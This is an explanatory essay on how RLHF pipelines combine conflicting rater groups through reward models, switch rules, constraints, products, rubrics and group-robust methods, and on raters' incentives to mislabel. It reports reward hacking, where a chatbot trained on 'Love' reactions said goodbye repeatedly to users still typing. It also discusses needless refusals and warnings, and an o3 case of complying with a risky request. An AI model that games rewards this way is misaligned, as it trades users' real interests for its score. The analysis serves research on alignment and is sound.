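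A dataset can settle a conflict before any reward model is trained on it. In UltraFeedback, a popular open dataset, GPT-4 scored four responses to each of 64,000 prompts on criteria such as helpfulness and honesty, so there were no raters with opposed jobs. *Helpful or Safe?* and *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) both describe the simplified version that many developers use, which marks the highest-scoring response as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected.

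In 2026, *Helpful or Safe?* reported how often other reward models agreed with this version's labels on 500 random pairs. Two general-purpose models agreed on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, while a scorer trained on safety data agreed on only 45.2%, slightly but significantly below chance (p = 0.033). The safety scorer was one component of the model that reached 74.6% with its usual mix of criteria, so the change of criterion probably explains much of the difference.

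The result supports the paper's view that the labels contain a particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety, since safety was not one of the four criteria behind them. But 45.2% is not far below half, and the safety scorer probably had little basis for choosing between two harmless responses. A test on prompts where helpfulness and safety clearly conflict would show more about how the labels trade one off against the other.

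Mixing label sources can also teach a reward model to score responses on something other than their substance. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million comparisons from public datasets to train a family of reward models. In early experiments, when they mixed pairs with opposite preferences, the models tended to learn irrelevant features such as text format. One plausible explanation is that when labels contradict each other on substance, a feature that happens to correlate with the choices becomes the best remaining predictor. For example, if an advocate and a gatekeeper disagree on whether to write an appeal, their labels might cancel out, and the model might learn to prefer bullet points instead.

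This evidence is weak, because Liu and colleagues gave no figures and kept the observation out of their main results as "under-studied". They did test mixing in general, in a comparison of about 40 datasets. A reward model trained on all of them averaged 68.9 across seven benchmarks, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset. The lowest average, 44.8, came from the harmlessness and red-teaming part of Anthropic's data. On a benchmark of ordinary users' preferences, the model trained on that part agreed with people only 41.9% of the time, worse than chance.

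To get better results, Liu and colleagues trained a "gold" reward model on labels that fewer than 20 trained raters had verified, and used it to help filter the remaining public comparisons. For an experimental model, they also reversed discarded labels and trained on those, which raised its benchmark average from 85.8 to 88.6. Reversing a wrong label corrected it, but if a label reflected a different mandate, discarding it would have removed that side's view, and reversing it would have turned it into a label favoring the other side. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may not fully capture minority preferences.

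They also found that they could avoid the irrelevant features by first getting a written specification of the preference behind each pair, then using it to avoid mixing conflicting preferences. This in effect reconstructs part of the hidden context after the fact.

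## Separate reward models and the rules that combine them

A developer who knows which group gave each label can train a separate reward model for each label source, instead of pooling the labels, and then combine the models' scores by a stated rule. A label source is a group of raters, users or AI graders who worked under one set of instructions.

The number of labels from each side then matters much less. In the pooled insurance example, replacing one gatekeeper in a team of 100 could switch the model's learned preference. With separate models, an extra gatekeeper makes the gatekeepers' score slightly more accurate but gives it no more weight, because whoever writes the combining rule sets that weight.

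### A switch between two scores

Meta trained Llama 2-Chat, a family of chatbots released in 2023, with two reward models. Its raters wrote prompts and compared pairs of responses under separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. For safety, Meta told them to concentrate on adversarial prompts.

Meta did not fully separate the training data for its two reward models. It trained the helpfulness model on all its helpfulness comparisons plus equal parts of safety comparisons and public data. It trained the safety model on its safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness data, plus about 10% helpfulness data, which made it better at choosing between two safe responses. On pairs from Meta's safety raters, the safety model agreed with the rater 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%, so the two scores probably overlapped more than their names suggest.

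Meta also settled one kind of conflict before training. It expected people to prefer the safer response, so it left out every safety comparison in which the rater had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, and those judgments had no effect on the model.

During reinforcement learning, a switch decided which score counted:

reward = safety score, if Meta had marked the prompt as a safety prompt or the safety score is below 0.15

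reward = helpfulness score, otherwise

Training then stretched the result with a logit function, ln(x / (1 - x)), rescaled it, and subtracted the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The safety raters always prevail on marked prompts. On other prompts, they prevail only when their score is below the threshold, and above it their score has no effect. Meta therefore decides conflicts between the raters by choosing which prompts to mark and where to put the threshold.

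Suppose a response to an unmarked prompt scores 0.9 for helpfulness. The table compares Meta's rule with two simpler ones at safety scores just below and just above the threshold.

| Safety score | Llama 2 switch | Equal average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.126 |
| 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.144 |

Raising the safety score by 0.02 barely changes the average or the product, but it raises the switch's reward by 0.76. After the logit and before rescaling, that reward rises from about -1.8 to 2.2. The language model therefore gets a much higher reward for bringing a response just over the threshold, but no further reward for making it safer. A small error by the safety model near 0.15 can also change which group of raters' judgments determines the reward.

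On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe responses scored that low. If the other 45% had been responses to unmarked prompts, the helpfulness score alone would have set their reward. A higher threshold would catch more unsafe responses, but the safety score would also set the reward for more harmless ones.

The jump can also favor a harmful response. Suppose that on an unmarked prompt the chatbot can give a harmful answer with a safety score of 0.14, or a perfectly safe refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.05. The harmful answer gets the higher reward because the rule uses the safety score for that answer and the helpfulness score for the refusal. Marking the prompt would fix this, so the rule relies heavily on Meta having identified risky prompts in advance.

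Switching between the reward models has an advantage over averaging their scores. Once a response is safe enough, the chatbot earns no extra reward for adding warnings just to raise its safety score. This advantage doesn't apply to marked prompts, where only the 10% of helpfulness data in the safety model's training mix discourages needless refusals.

### A limit on average harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had the same raters judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The raters first checked each response against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it fell into none of them. They then ranked the responses to each prompt once on each criterion. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer can rank first for helpfulness and last for harmlessness.

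Raters agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness judgments and 66.5% of safety judgments, compared with 61.7% of single overall preferences. These are raw percentages and the differences are modest, but they suggest some disagreement came from how raters weighed helpfulness against safety.

The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harm labels, with zero cost as the boundary between safe and harmful. They then trained the chatbot to get the highest average reward under a limit:

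average cost + d ≤ 0

The developer chooses d, and a larger d demands more safety. Training enforces the limit by raising the combined score, reward - λ × cost. The multiplier λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once it is below.

Suppose a blunt answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, while a guarded answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of -1. When λ is 0.2, the blunt answer scores higher, 1.8 to 1.2. When λ is 1, the guarded answer scores higher, 2 to 1. The two answers tie when λ is 0.5. Harm labels prevail while the chatbot is over its limit, d, and helpfulness labels gain influence once it is within the limit, so the outcome ultimately depends on where d is set.

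The limit applies to the average cost, so individual responses can exceed it. If nine responses in ten have a cost of -1 and the tenth has a cost of 9, the average is 0 and the chatbot meets the limit when d is 0. Dai and colleagues first applied the limit to every response, but switched to the average because the stricter version was hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists stricter successors, including one that requires high statistical confidence that the chatbot meets the limit and one that constrains the whole distribution of costs.

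Three rounds of training cut the share of responses that the researchers' raters judged harmful from 53.1% to 2.5% on the researchers' test prompts. Human evaluators also found the final chatbot more helpful than the original, a small open model called Alpaca-7B. From the second round, the researchers added prompts from their own attacks on the chatbot, so the improvement reflects better prompts as well as the combining rule.

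They also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 in place of the changing λ. Very low and very high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and GPT-4 judged even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 to be worse than the adaptive method. In principle, a fixed weight equal to the final λ represents the same compromise, so the advantage probably comes from adjusting the weight as the chatbot changes and from not having to guess the right one beforehand.

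### Sums and products

Before either of these systems, DeepMind combined two label sources in a chatbot called Sparrow, described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022). In one task, raters picked the best of several responses. In another, they tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule and then said whether it had. There were 23 rules, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. One kind of reward model predicted raters' preferences, and another predicted the probability that Sparrow had followed each rule.

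The researchers combined these scores in two ways. In training, they put both on a common scale, averaged the rule scores, and added that average to the preference score. When Sparrow later chose among several drafts, they multiplied a preference score between 0 and 1 by the geometric mean of the rule scores, which is the 23rd root of their product if all 23 rules apply.

Neither method gives a single rule much influence. Suppose a draft certainly followed 22 rules but has only a 1% chance of having followed the 23rd. The ordinary average of these probabilities falls only to 0.96, and the geometric mean to 0.82. If the draft's preference score from raters is 0.9, multiplying it by the geometric mean gives a total of 0.74, which beats a fully compliant draft with a preference score of 0.7. Each added rule dilutes the others, so the number of rules helps determine whose judgment prevails.

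When people tried to make Sparrow break a specific rule, it did so in 8% of conversations. Training on preferences alone made its answers more popular but led it to break rules more often. The full system did not improve on some rules, including those on medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suspect several causes, one of which is that many preference raters had never done the rule task and may have rewarded rule-breaking answers without knowing it.

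OpenAI simply multiplied the separate reward scores together when it trained GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that earlier models learned to comply or refuse based on the user's apparent intent. When someone asked in neutral technical language for the current and wiring needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge remotely, OpenAI's o3 model gave full details. When the request sounded slightly more suspicious, o3 refused.

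The new method scores the response instead, with this reward:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A response that fully complies with OpenAI's content policy gets 1 for safety, a severe violation gets 0, and a minor or borderline one gets a score in between. A response can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering a safe alternative. GPT-5 declined to give the firing details but offered a checklist of questions for the equipment's supplier.

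The reward multiplies the helpfulness and safety scores, so a severe violation, which scores 0 for safety, gets 0 however helpful it is. A borderline violation can still score higher than a refusal. A response with 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety gets 0.45, while a fully compliant refusal with 0.4 for helpfulness gets 0.40. The formula has no weights, so the outcome of a conflict between helpfulness and safety depends on how the graders set their scales. If OpenAI graded the same borderline violation at 0.4 for safety, it would get 0.36, and the refusal would score higher.

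Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two otherwise matching models, one with the new reward and one to refuse. Outside reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy judged the models' answers to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusing model, and found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Because the reviewers applied their own standards, this is good evidence that the method reduces needless refusals without an obvious loss of safety.

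The automatic tests are less independent because they rewarded much the same behaviour as the training did. They scored a hard refusal 1 out of 4 for helpfulness and a reply with safety education at least 2. The new model was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests for illicit help, though its failures tended to be less severe.

The product and the switch can rank the two MRI responses differently. The table reuses the scores from the earlier rubric example. The help score serves as the advocate's score (1 for response A, 0.3 for response B), and the restraint score serves as the reviewer's (0.2 for A, 1 for B).

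| Rule | Response A | Response B | Who prevails | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch at 0.15, unmarked prompt | 1 | 0.3 | Advocate | Marking the prompt, or a threshold between 0.2 and 1 |
| Equal average | 0.6 | 0.65 | Reviewer | A weight on help above about 0.53 |
| Product | 0.2 | 0.3 | Reviewer | A restraint score above 0.3 for A |
| Most help, with average restraint of at least 0.5 | Given 62.5% of the time | Given 37.5% of the time | Neither outright | A stricter or looser limit |

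In the last row, the best policy is a mixture because the limit applies to an average. A real limit would cover all prompts together, so the assistant might always write the appeal letter and compensate with extra restraint on other prompts.

### Users' reactions as a third source

Helpfulness and safety raters both work for the developer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) added labels from users of Meta's chatbot, whom nobody instructs or pays. Users can give a message a "Love" reaction, a heart emoji, but only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million messages to predict these reactions, raising the share of messages with a reaction to 10% so that the model had enough examples to learn from.

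Three versions of a chatbot were trained with the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights on Love. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | -4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | -16% | 2.8% |

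A 28% increase is about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The smaller gain is uncertain, since its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1% to 19%. The safety score fell by a similar amount in both versions that used Love.

The increase in goodbyes is an example of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to raise its score without doing what the developer wanted. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the Love model gave high scores to farewells. With a weight of 0.3, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. Both Love-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

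The weights settled conflicts only indirectly, because each reward model scored its own set of prompts. Safety raters' labels determined the reward on adversarial prompts, and the Love model determined it on prompts drawn from ordinary use. As with Anthropic's red-teamers and helpfulness raters, the two sources could clash when the chatbot carried a habit from one kind of prompt to the other. For example, the Love model tended to mark down proper refusals. Filtering its training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the safety reward to counteract that tendency.

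Users' reactions also don't represent users' interests alone. Han and colleagues chose Love over the thumbs-up partly because it better predicted whether people would still be using Meta AI a week later, which matters to Meta whether or not it is good for the user. OpenAI also used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025.

For future work, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding Love only when the helpfulness score is already high. Helpfulness raters would then set a minimum standard, and users, through their reactions, would choose among the answers that met it. An answer with an unnecessary goodbye would probably fall below that standard.

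### Points in a rubric

A rubric can combine several mandates in one list by adding points for what an advocate wants and subtracting points for what a gatekeeper fears. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard weighted sum, which divides a response's total by the most points it could earn. Totals below 0 become 0.

Suppose a rubric for the MRI question gives 8 points for drafting an appeal, 3 for explaining how to find the reason for the refusal, and -4 for asserting a medical fact without evidence. Response A gets 8 - 4 = 4 of 11 possible points, or 0.36. Response B gets 3 of 11, or 0.27. The advocate's side wins, and the penalty would have to be more than 5 points for the reviewer's side to win.

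*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this problem compensation, because a response can make up for missing a critical criterion by satisfying easier ones. One remedy is to group criteria so that a response gets the points only if it meets all of them. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, instead uses a veto that takes away all of a response's positive credit if it makes a listed mistake. With that rule, response A would get 0 and response B would win, however many points the appeal letter was worth.

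A criterion's label can overstate its effect on the reward. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), the instructions for the AI model that writes the rubrics define an "Essential" criterion as one whose omission "invalidates the response". Under a weighted sum, though, a response that omits it loses only that criterion's points and can still outscore one that includes it.

Minor differences between formulas matter less than they might seem to. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a response earns points for avoiding each listed fault rather than losing points for committing it. With the same criteria and points, this ranks responses to a prompt exactly as the standard formula does, except among those whose totals would be below 0. The standard formula scores all of those as 0, so further faults don't lower the score of a response already at 0.

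Two criteria worth equal points in a rubric may not have equal influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that AI judges separate good and bad responses more sharply on some criteria than on others. If a judge gives 0.9 or 0.1 for "drafts an appeal" but 0.6 or 0.4 for "avoids unsupported claims", meeting the first adds 0.8 and meeting the second adds 0.2, so the advocate's criterion counts four times as much. A developer can detect this imbalance by comparing the judge's scores for responses that do and don't meet each criterion.

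A rubric can contain points that no rater chose. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several leading AI models propose criteria for each prompt, and another step merges them into a final list with weights. A developer using such a system can tell from a rubric which side it favours, but may find it hard to say whose judgment the weights express.

### Protecting the worst-off group

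The rules so far give each source a fixed role, such as a weight or a veto. Another approach gives priority to whichever group the current model serves worst. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trains a reward model for each group, then repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the chatbot to raise that group's reward.

The method doesn't require knowing the groups in advance. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each model on its assigned raters, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. In a test with 60 simulated raters from two groups, it sorted everyone correctly after four rounds. Real raters with noisier opinions would presumably be harder to sort.

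The researchers also measured how well a single pooled reward model predicts a minority's choices. When the two groups were the same size, the model predicted one group's choices 70.4% of the time. When the other group was ten times as large, its accuracy for the first group fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

The evidence that their method helps is weaker. GPT-4 judged how often each trained chatbot beat the original on 50 prompts, by each group's standards. For one pair of groups, MaxMin beat the original 57.5% and 60.0% of the time, compared with 55.1% and 45.1% for pooled training with a ten-to-one ratio between the groups. But MaxMin appears to have been trained on evenly balanced groups. Pooled training with balanced groups, a fairer comparison, won 56.0% and 52.0% of the time, so MaxMin's largest advantage was 8 percentage points, or about four prompts.

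In another test, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones. MaxMin produced reviews that were positive and short. These wishes are compatible, but there may be no answer that satisfies both an advocate and a gatekeeper.

In the insurance example, no such answer exists. Advocates valued the full appeal at 10 and the explanation of criteria at 1, while gatekeepers valued them at 1 and 3. If the model writes the appeal a share p of the time and explains the criteria otherwise, advocates get 1 + 9p on average and gatekeepers get 3 - 2p. The worse-off group does best when these averages are equal, at p = 2/11, so the method would have the model write the appeal about 18% of the time, even if more advocates were hired.

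However, comparisons can't establish who is worst off. Adding 10 to every gatekeeper score would fit the labels equally well, but advocates would then always have the lower average, and the model would write the appeal every time. The developer has to set each group's zero point, perhaps at the value of the starting model's answers, and this choice can determine which group's preferences the model follows.

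*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem of the missing zero by comparing how badly the model predicts each group's choices. Groups with larger accumulated errors get more weight in the next update. The paper mentions company teams as one kind of group, which could include advocates and gatekeepers. In a test on survey answers from five countries, the method improved results for the worst-served group and narrowed the gaps between groups.

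Weighting groups by prediction error introduces a different bias. If one group's raters choose almost at random, no model can predict their choices well, so the method will keep giving that group extra weight. A developer should therefore check how consistent each group's choices are before treating high error as a sign of neglect. Ramesh and colleagues also offer a parameter that trades the worst group's result against the average, but they leave the question of how to set it to future research.

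Their model also receives the group's name with each prompt, so it can learn to answer each group differently. This works if an insurer and a patients' organisation each run their own assistant, but it doesn't settle what a single assistant should tell a patient when the insurer is paying for it.

### What these methods need to know

Most of these methods need more information than an ordinary preference dataset contains. Meta needed to know whether a comparison came from the helpfulness or the safety task. Dai and colleagues needed two rankings and a safety label, where ordinary training needs one choice. Ramesh and colleagues need each rater's group. MaxMin infers the groups but still needs a record of which labels came from the same person. Jury learning, which predicts how a chosen panel of raters would vote, needs the same record. Distributional preference learning needs none of this,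 but a developer can't use it to identify which group objects.

Recording the source of a label takes little effort when the label is given and may be impossible afterwards. If a dataset holds only a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, MaxMin has no basis for sorting the comparisons. Running several reward models is more demanding. DeepMind had to keep five models in memory at once while training Sparrow, and fit them by sharing most of their layers.

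The record also has to separate the groups of raters that disagree. If an insurer files the labels of its patient advocates and its compliance reviewers together under "helpfulness", the helpfulness model will pool them, so a separate safety model won't resolve the two groups' dispute over the appeal letter.

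## Raters who gain from a particular result

The methods described so far treat each label as sincere, even when they keep different groups' labels apart. But a rater may have reasons to give a false label. An advocate who wants the assistant to write appeal letters might give false labels to bring that about. A contractor with no interest in appeal letters might give whichever label seems most likely to pass a quality check, to keep the job. These raters would know that their labels were false, unlike the forensic experts who favoured the side that hired them, who seem to have believed their own scores.

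The two motives need different remedies. Checks that catch careless work do little against an advocate who lies carefully. A voting rule that removes the advocate's reason to lie doesn't stop a contractor from guessing what the checker wants.

### How advocates can win by lying

In the insurance example, advocates rank the full appeal (A) first, the explanation of criteria (B) second and the referral (C) last, while gatekeepers rank them B, C, A. When advocates supply 60% of the labels and all raters report their rankings honestly, B has the highest average win rate and so the highest score.

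Advocates can change the winner without changing their answer in any comparison that involves A. They only have to choose the referral over the explanation whenever the two are compared, as if their ranking were A, C, B.

| Advocates report | Gatekeepers report | A's average win rate | B's | C's | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (honest) | B, C, A (honest) | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | B |
| A, C, B (false) | B, C, A (honest) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | A |
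| A, C, B (false) | C, B, A (false) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | C |
| A, B, C (honest) | C, B, A (false) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | A |

The lie doesn't need every advocate's help. B falls behind A once slightly more than a third of the advocates take part.

Gatekeepers can respond by lying too. If they pretend to like the referral best, C wins, which they prefer to A. But both groups prefer B to C, and B would have won if both had been honest. None of the four combinations of honest and false reports is stable, because one side can always do better by changing its report.

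To lie effectively, raters need to know how the developer combines labels, roughly how the other side will vote, and which responses come up often. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that raters become strategic once they understand the rule. A contractor working alone probably knows too little to try, but a patients' organisation that supplied 60 raters could learn enough and tell them all how to vote. This lie would be fairly easy to spot, because a sincere patient advocate has no obvious reason to prefer a bare referral to an explanation.

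If the developer took a majority vote on each pair first, A would win with honest labels and neither group could change that by lying. With other preferences, however, raters can gain by lying under majority voting too.

### Training methods that reward honesty

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked whether a training method could be strategyproof, meaning that no rater can gain by reporting a false preference. They assume that raters weight known features of a response differently, and that each rater wants the finished model to do well by their own weights. The developer estimates each rater's weights from that rater's comparisons alone. A rater who always chooses the same way appears to have a stronger preference than one who does so 73% of the time.

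Existing methods fail the test even with two raters. Suppose one rater cares only about help with the appeal and the other cares only about restraint. A balanced answer scores 0.5 on both features, and a bold answer scores 0.75 on help and 0 on restraint. A method that adds up the raters' rewards picks the balanced answer, which totals 1, over the bold answer, which totals 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike restraint as much as they like help, their reported reward for the balanced answer falls to 0. The totals become 0.5 for the balanced answer and 0.75 for the bold one, so the method picks the bold answer. The first rater's real reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other rater's falls from 0.5 to 0.

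A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which gives priority to the worst-off group. If the second rater values both features equally, honest reports lead to the balanced answer. If the first rater claims that this answer is worthless, that rater appears to be the worst off and gets the bold answer instead.

In the worst case, one liar among many raters can reduce the total benefit almost to zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues show this with a rater who claims to care intensely about a feature that nobody values, including the liar. The other raters' preferences are so weak that this one false claim outweighs them all combined. Rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size would prevent this outcome if there were at least three raters, but it would not stop manipulation in general.

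Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any fully strategyproof method has a worst case in which it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total reward. That limit is half with two raters and 1% with a hundred.

The proof treats training as an election. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that a voting rule that chooses a single winner and can elect any of three or more options is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, which always elects one particular voter's favourite. Suppose the dictator values one answer at 1 and another at just under 1, while everyone else values the first answer at almost 0 and the second at 1. The dictator's choice produces a total value of about 1, when the other answer would have produced almost k. A rule could avoid a dictator by considering only two fixed answers, but both might be useless to everyone.

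Choosing the dictator by lottery is also strategyproof and has the same worst case, but it can do much better in practice. In the insurance example, a randomly chosen rater would pick A 60% of the time and B 40%. With the values used earlier, the average benefit would be 4.56, or 71% of the 6.4 that always choosing A would provide.

To do better than 1/k, Kleine Buening and colleagues relax the goal to *approximate* strategyproofness and add assumptions. Their algorithm, the pessimistic median, has five steps:

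1. Estimate each rater's feature weights from that rater's comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry model.
2. Put a margin of error around each estimate. The margin shrinks as the rater labels more pairs.
3. Take the median weight on each feature across all raters. Do this for every combination of weights within the margins, which gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each possible way of responding by how well it does under the least favourable medians in the set.
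5. Choose the way of responding with the highest score.

Using the median makes exaggeration pointless. Suppose five raters give "drafts an appeal" weights of -2, -1, 1, 2 and 3. The median is 1 and the average is 0.6. If the rater who gave 3 claims 300 instead, the average rises to 60 but the median stays at 1. That rater could change the median only by claiming a weight below 1, which would lower it when the rater wants it higher.

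Raters still have some reason to lie, because errors in the estimates can turn a small positive median into a negative one. The limit on what a rater can gain by lying is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per rater, so quadrupling the comparisons halves the limit. Each rater must also compare a wide range of responses, including kinds the model would produce only if a rater lied.

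The algorithm assumes that a developer can raise or lower each feature independently. This assumption may fail in the very cases where raters' mandates conflict. For example, if the assistant can't argue a patient's case without making claims it hasn't checked, making it more helpful also makes it less restrained, and a rater might gain by lying about one feature to get more of the other.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that the algorithm approaches the best policy as raters and comparisons increase, but they assume that the median is close to the average in a large group, which may not hold when raters form two unequal camps. If 60% of raters give a feature a weight of 1 and 40% give it -2, the median is 1 and the average is -0.2, however many raters take part. The algorithm would then encourage a feature that does more harm than good by the raters' own weights. Using the median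 protects against a gatekeeper who exaggerates, but it also discounts the strength of a sincere objection.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study a different compromise, which is to hold a separate vote on each choice between two answers. Under the same assumption that raters' values are weighted sums of known features, they show that this vote is strategyproof, because a rater with only two options gains nothing by voting for the one they like less. However, the vote ignores how much the choice matters to each rater, and the analysis doesn't address how to estimate preferences from noisy comparisons.

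*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a method that limits how much a group can gain by lying and gives each group a reason to name its real favourite. That would not rule out every kind of lie, since the advocates in the insurance example named their real favourite and lied only about the other two answers.

### Labelling to keep the job

Most contractors probably have more at stake in their next pay cheque than in what a chatbot says about insurance. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes their working conditions in the United States. The advocacy group TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America, published it in September 2025.

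Researchers surveyed 160 people who do data work for AI companies and interviewed 15 of them. Only 14% said their employer's standards for staying in good standing were completely clear, while 50% found them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. Of those surveyed, 31% had been suspended, usually without pay. About 69% had target times for their tasks, and more than half of that group thought the targets were often too short for accurate work.

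This is a union's account of workers it represents or hopes to organise. It recruited participants through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted people with complaints, so the percentages may not hold for raters in general. Research without union backing raises some of the same concerns. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes a university team's 137 interviews, which found that algorithms often decide which tasks European data workers get, for reasons the workers can't see. Raters with other income risk less by giving an unexpected answer, and *Ghostwork* reports that about 8% of platform workers depend on data work as their main income. In the American survey, 45% had no other job.

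*The Problems with Proxies* (2024) looks at how the people who commission the work use entry requirements, trial tasks and later checks to identify "good" data and remove "bad" workers. A rater who prefers response A in the MRI pair but thinks the reference label is probably B will choose B to pass, so the label will record the rater's guess about the checker's opinion.

If a compliance team wrote the reference labels, patient advocates who wanted to keep their jobs would start labelling like gatekeepers. Inter-rater reliability would rise, and the developer might conclude that better training had resolved the disagreement. Recording each rater's role would make this worse in one respect, because patient advocates would appear to approve of the guarded answer.

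Payment can also distort red-teaming. One former worker for the platform Outlier told the union's researchers about tasks with a two-hour limit and no pay for anyone who failed to break the model in time. These terms give a red-teamer a reason to reuse an attack known to work, or to count a borderline reply as a successful attack. The red-teamer would earn nothing for two hours of unsuccessful attacks, even though they would be useful evidence that the model is robust.

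Time pressure creates another temptation, to let an AI model produce the label, as some contractors have done.

### Paying for honest labels

A developer could try to pay raters for honest labels. Most research on this concerns raters who might be lazy rather than raters who serve a side. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) links pay to performance on test items and assumes that a rater weighs the money against the effort. This works best when nobody could reasonably dispute the answers to the test items, because otherwise the payment rewards agreement with whoever wrote the items.

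To address this problem, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose in *How Humans Help LLMs* to test whether each rater's own labels are consistent with one another. In their model, a rater either considers a comparison carefully or chooses at random. They test for self-consistency because comparing a rater's labels with an expert's can make honest disagreement look like carelessness.

They also compare two pay schemes. One gives a bonus to raters who pass a threshold, and the other raises pay steadily with measured quality. Both fall short of what a developer could achieve by observing quality directly, but the gap closes faster under the steady scheme. Going from 100 checked labels to 400 shrinks it by about three quarters under the steady scheme and by a little more than half under the bonus scheme. No other type of contract closes the gap at a faster rate than the steady one.

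Self-consistency checks protect a patient advocate who sincerely disagrees with the compliance team, but they would also reward an advocate who tells the same lie about B and C every time.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) covers two ways to pay for truthful reports when there is no correct answer to check them against. One of them, peer prediction, pays raters according to how well their labels predict a colleague's. Simply paying for agreement would push raters in the minority to hide their views. Suppose a colleague has an 80% chance of preferring A when the rater prefers A, and a 60% chance when the rater prefers B. A rater who prefers B would then be more likely to agree with a colleague by choosing A.

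Peer prediction avoids this by turning each label into a forecast. If you choose A, the system forecasts an 80% chance that your colleague chooses A, and if you choose B, it forecasts 60%. One possible payment is:

payment = 1 - (1 - p)²

Here p is the forecast probability of the colleague's actual choice. Someone who really prefers B earns 0.76 on average by choosing B and 0.72 by choosing A, so the honest choice earns slightly more.

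The developer has to know the 80% and 60% in advance, and the colleague has to be honest. Raters could also earn well by agreeing to choose A every time.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec proposed in 2004, doesn't require the developer to know these probabilities. Raters give their own answer and estimate how many others will give each answer. The payment rewards accurate estimates and answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

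bonus for an answer = ln(actual share / typical predicted share)

If 40% of raters choose B but the typical prediction was 25%, B earns ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47. If the other 60% choose A and the typical prediction was 75%, A earns ln(0.60/0.75) = -0.22. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about others' opinions. Someone who prefers B will usually expect B to be more common than other people do, and so expect it to earn the bonus. The method requires many raters who start from similar beliefs about the group and update them sensibly.

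Both schemes assume that raters care about the payment and not about what the model learns. In the peer prediction example, honesty is worth an extra 0.04 per comparison. If the maximum payment were a dollar, an advocate would lose 4 cents for each lie, which a patients' organisation might reimburse. The truth serum also assumes shared beliefs, which makes it poorly suited to opposed groups, since advocates and gatekeepers may have different ideas of what a typical rater thinks.

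### When the inspected company pays the inspector

The strongest evidence that changing incentives can change reports comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with high pollution potential had to hire and pay private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than the required measurements would usually cost. Auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit, and 29% of the readings in the ordinary system falsely showed that a plant complied.

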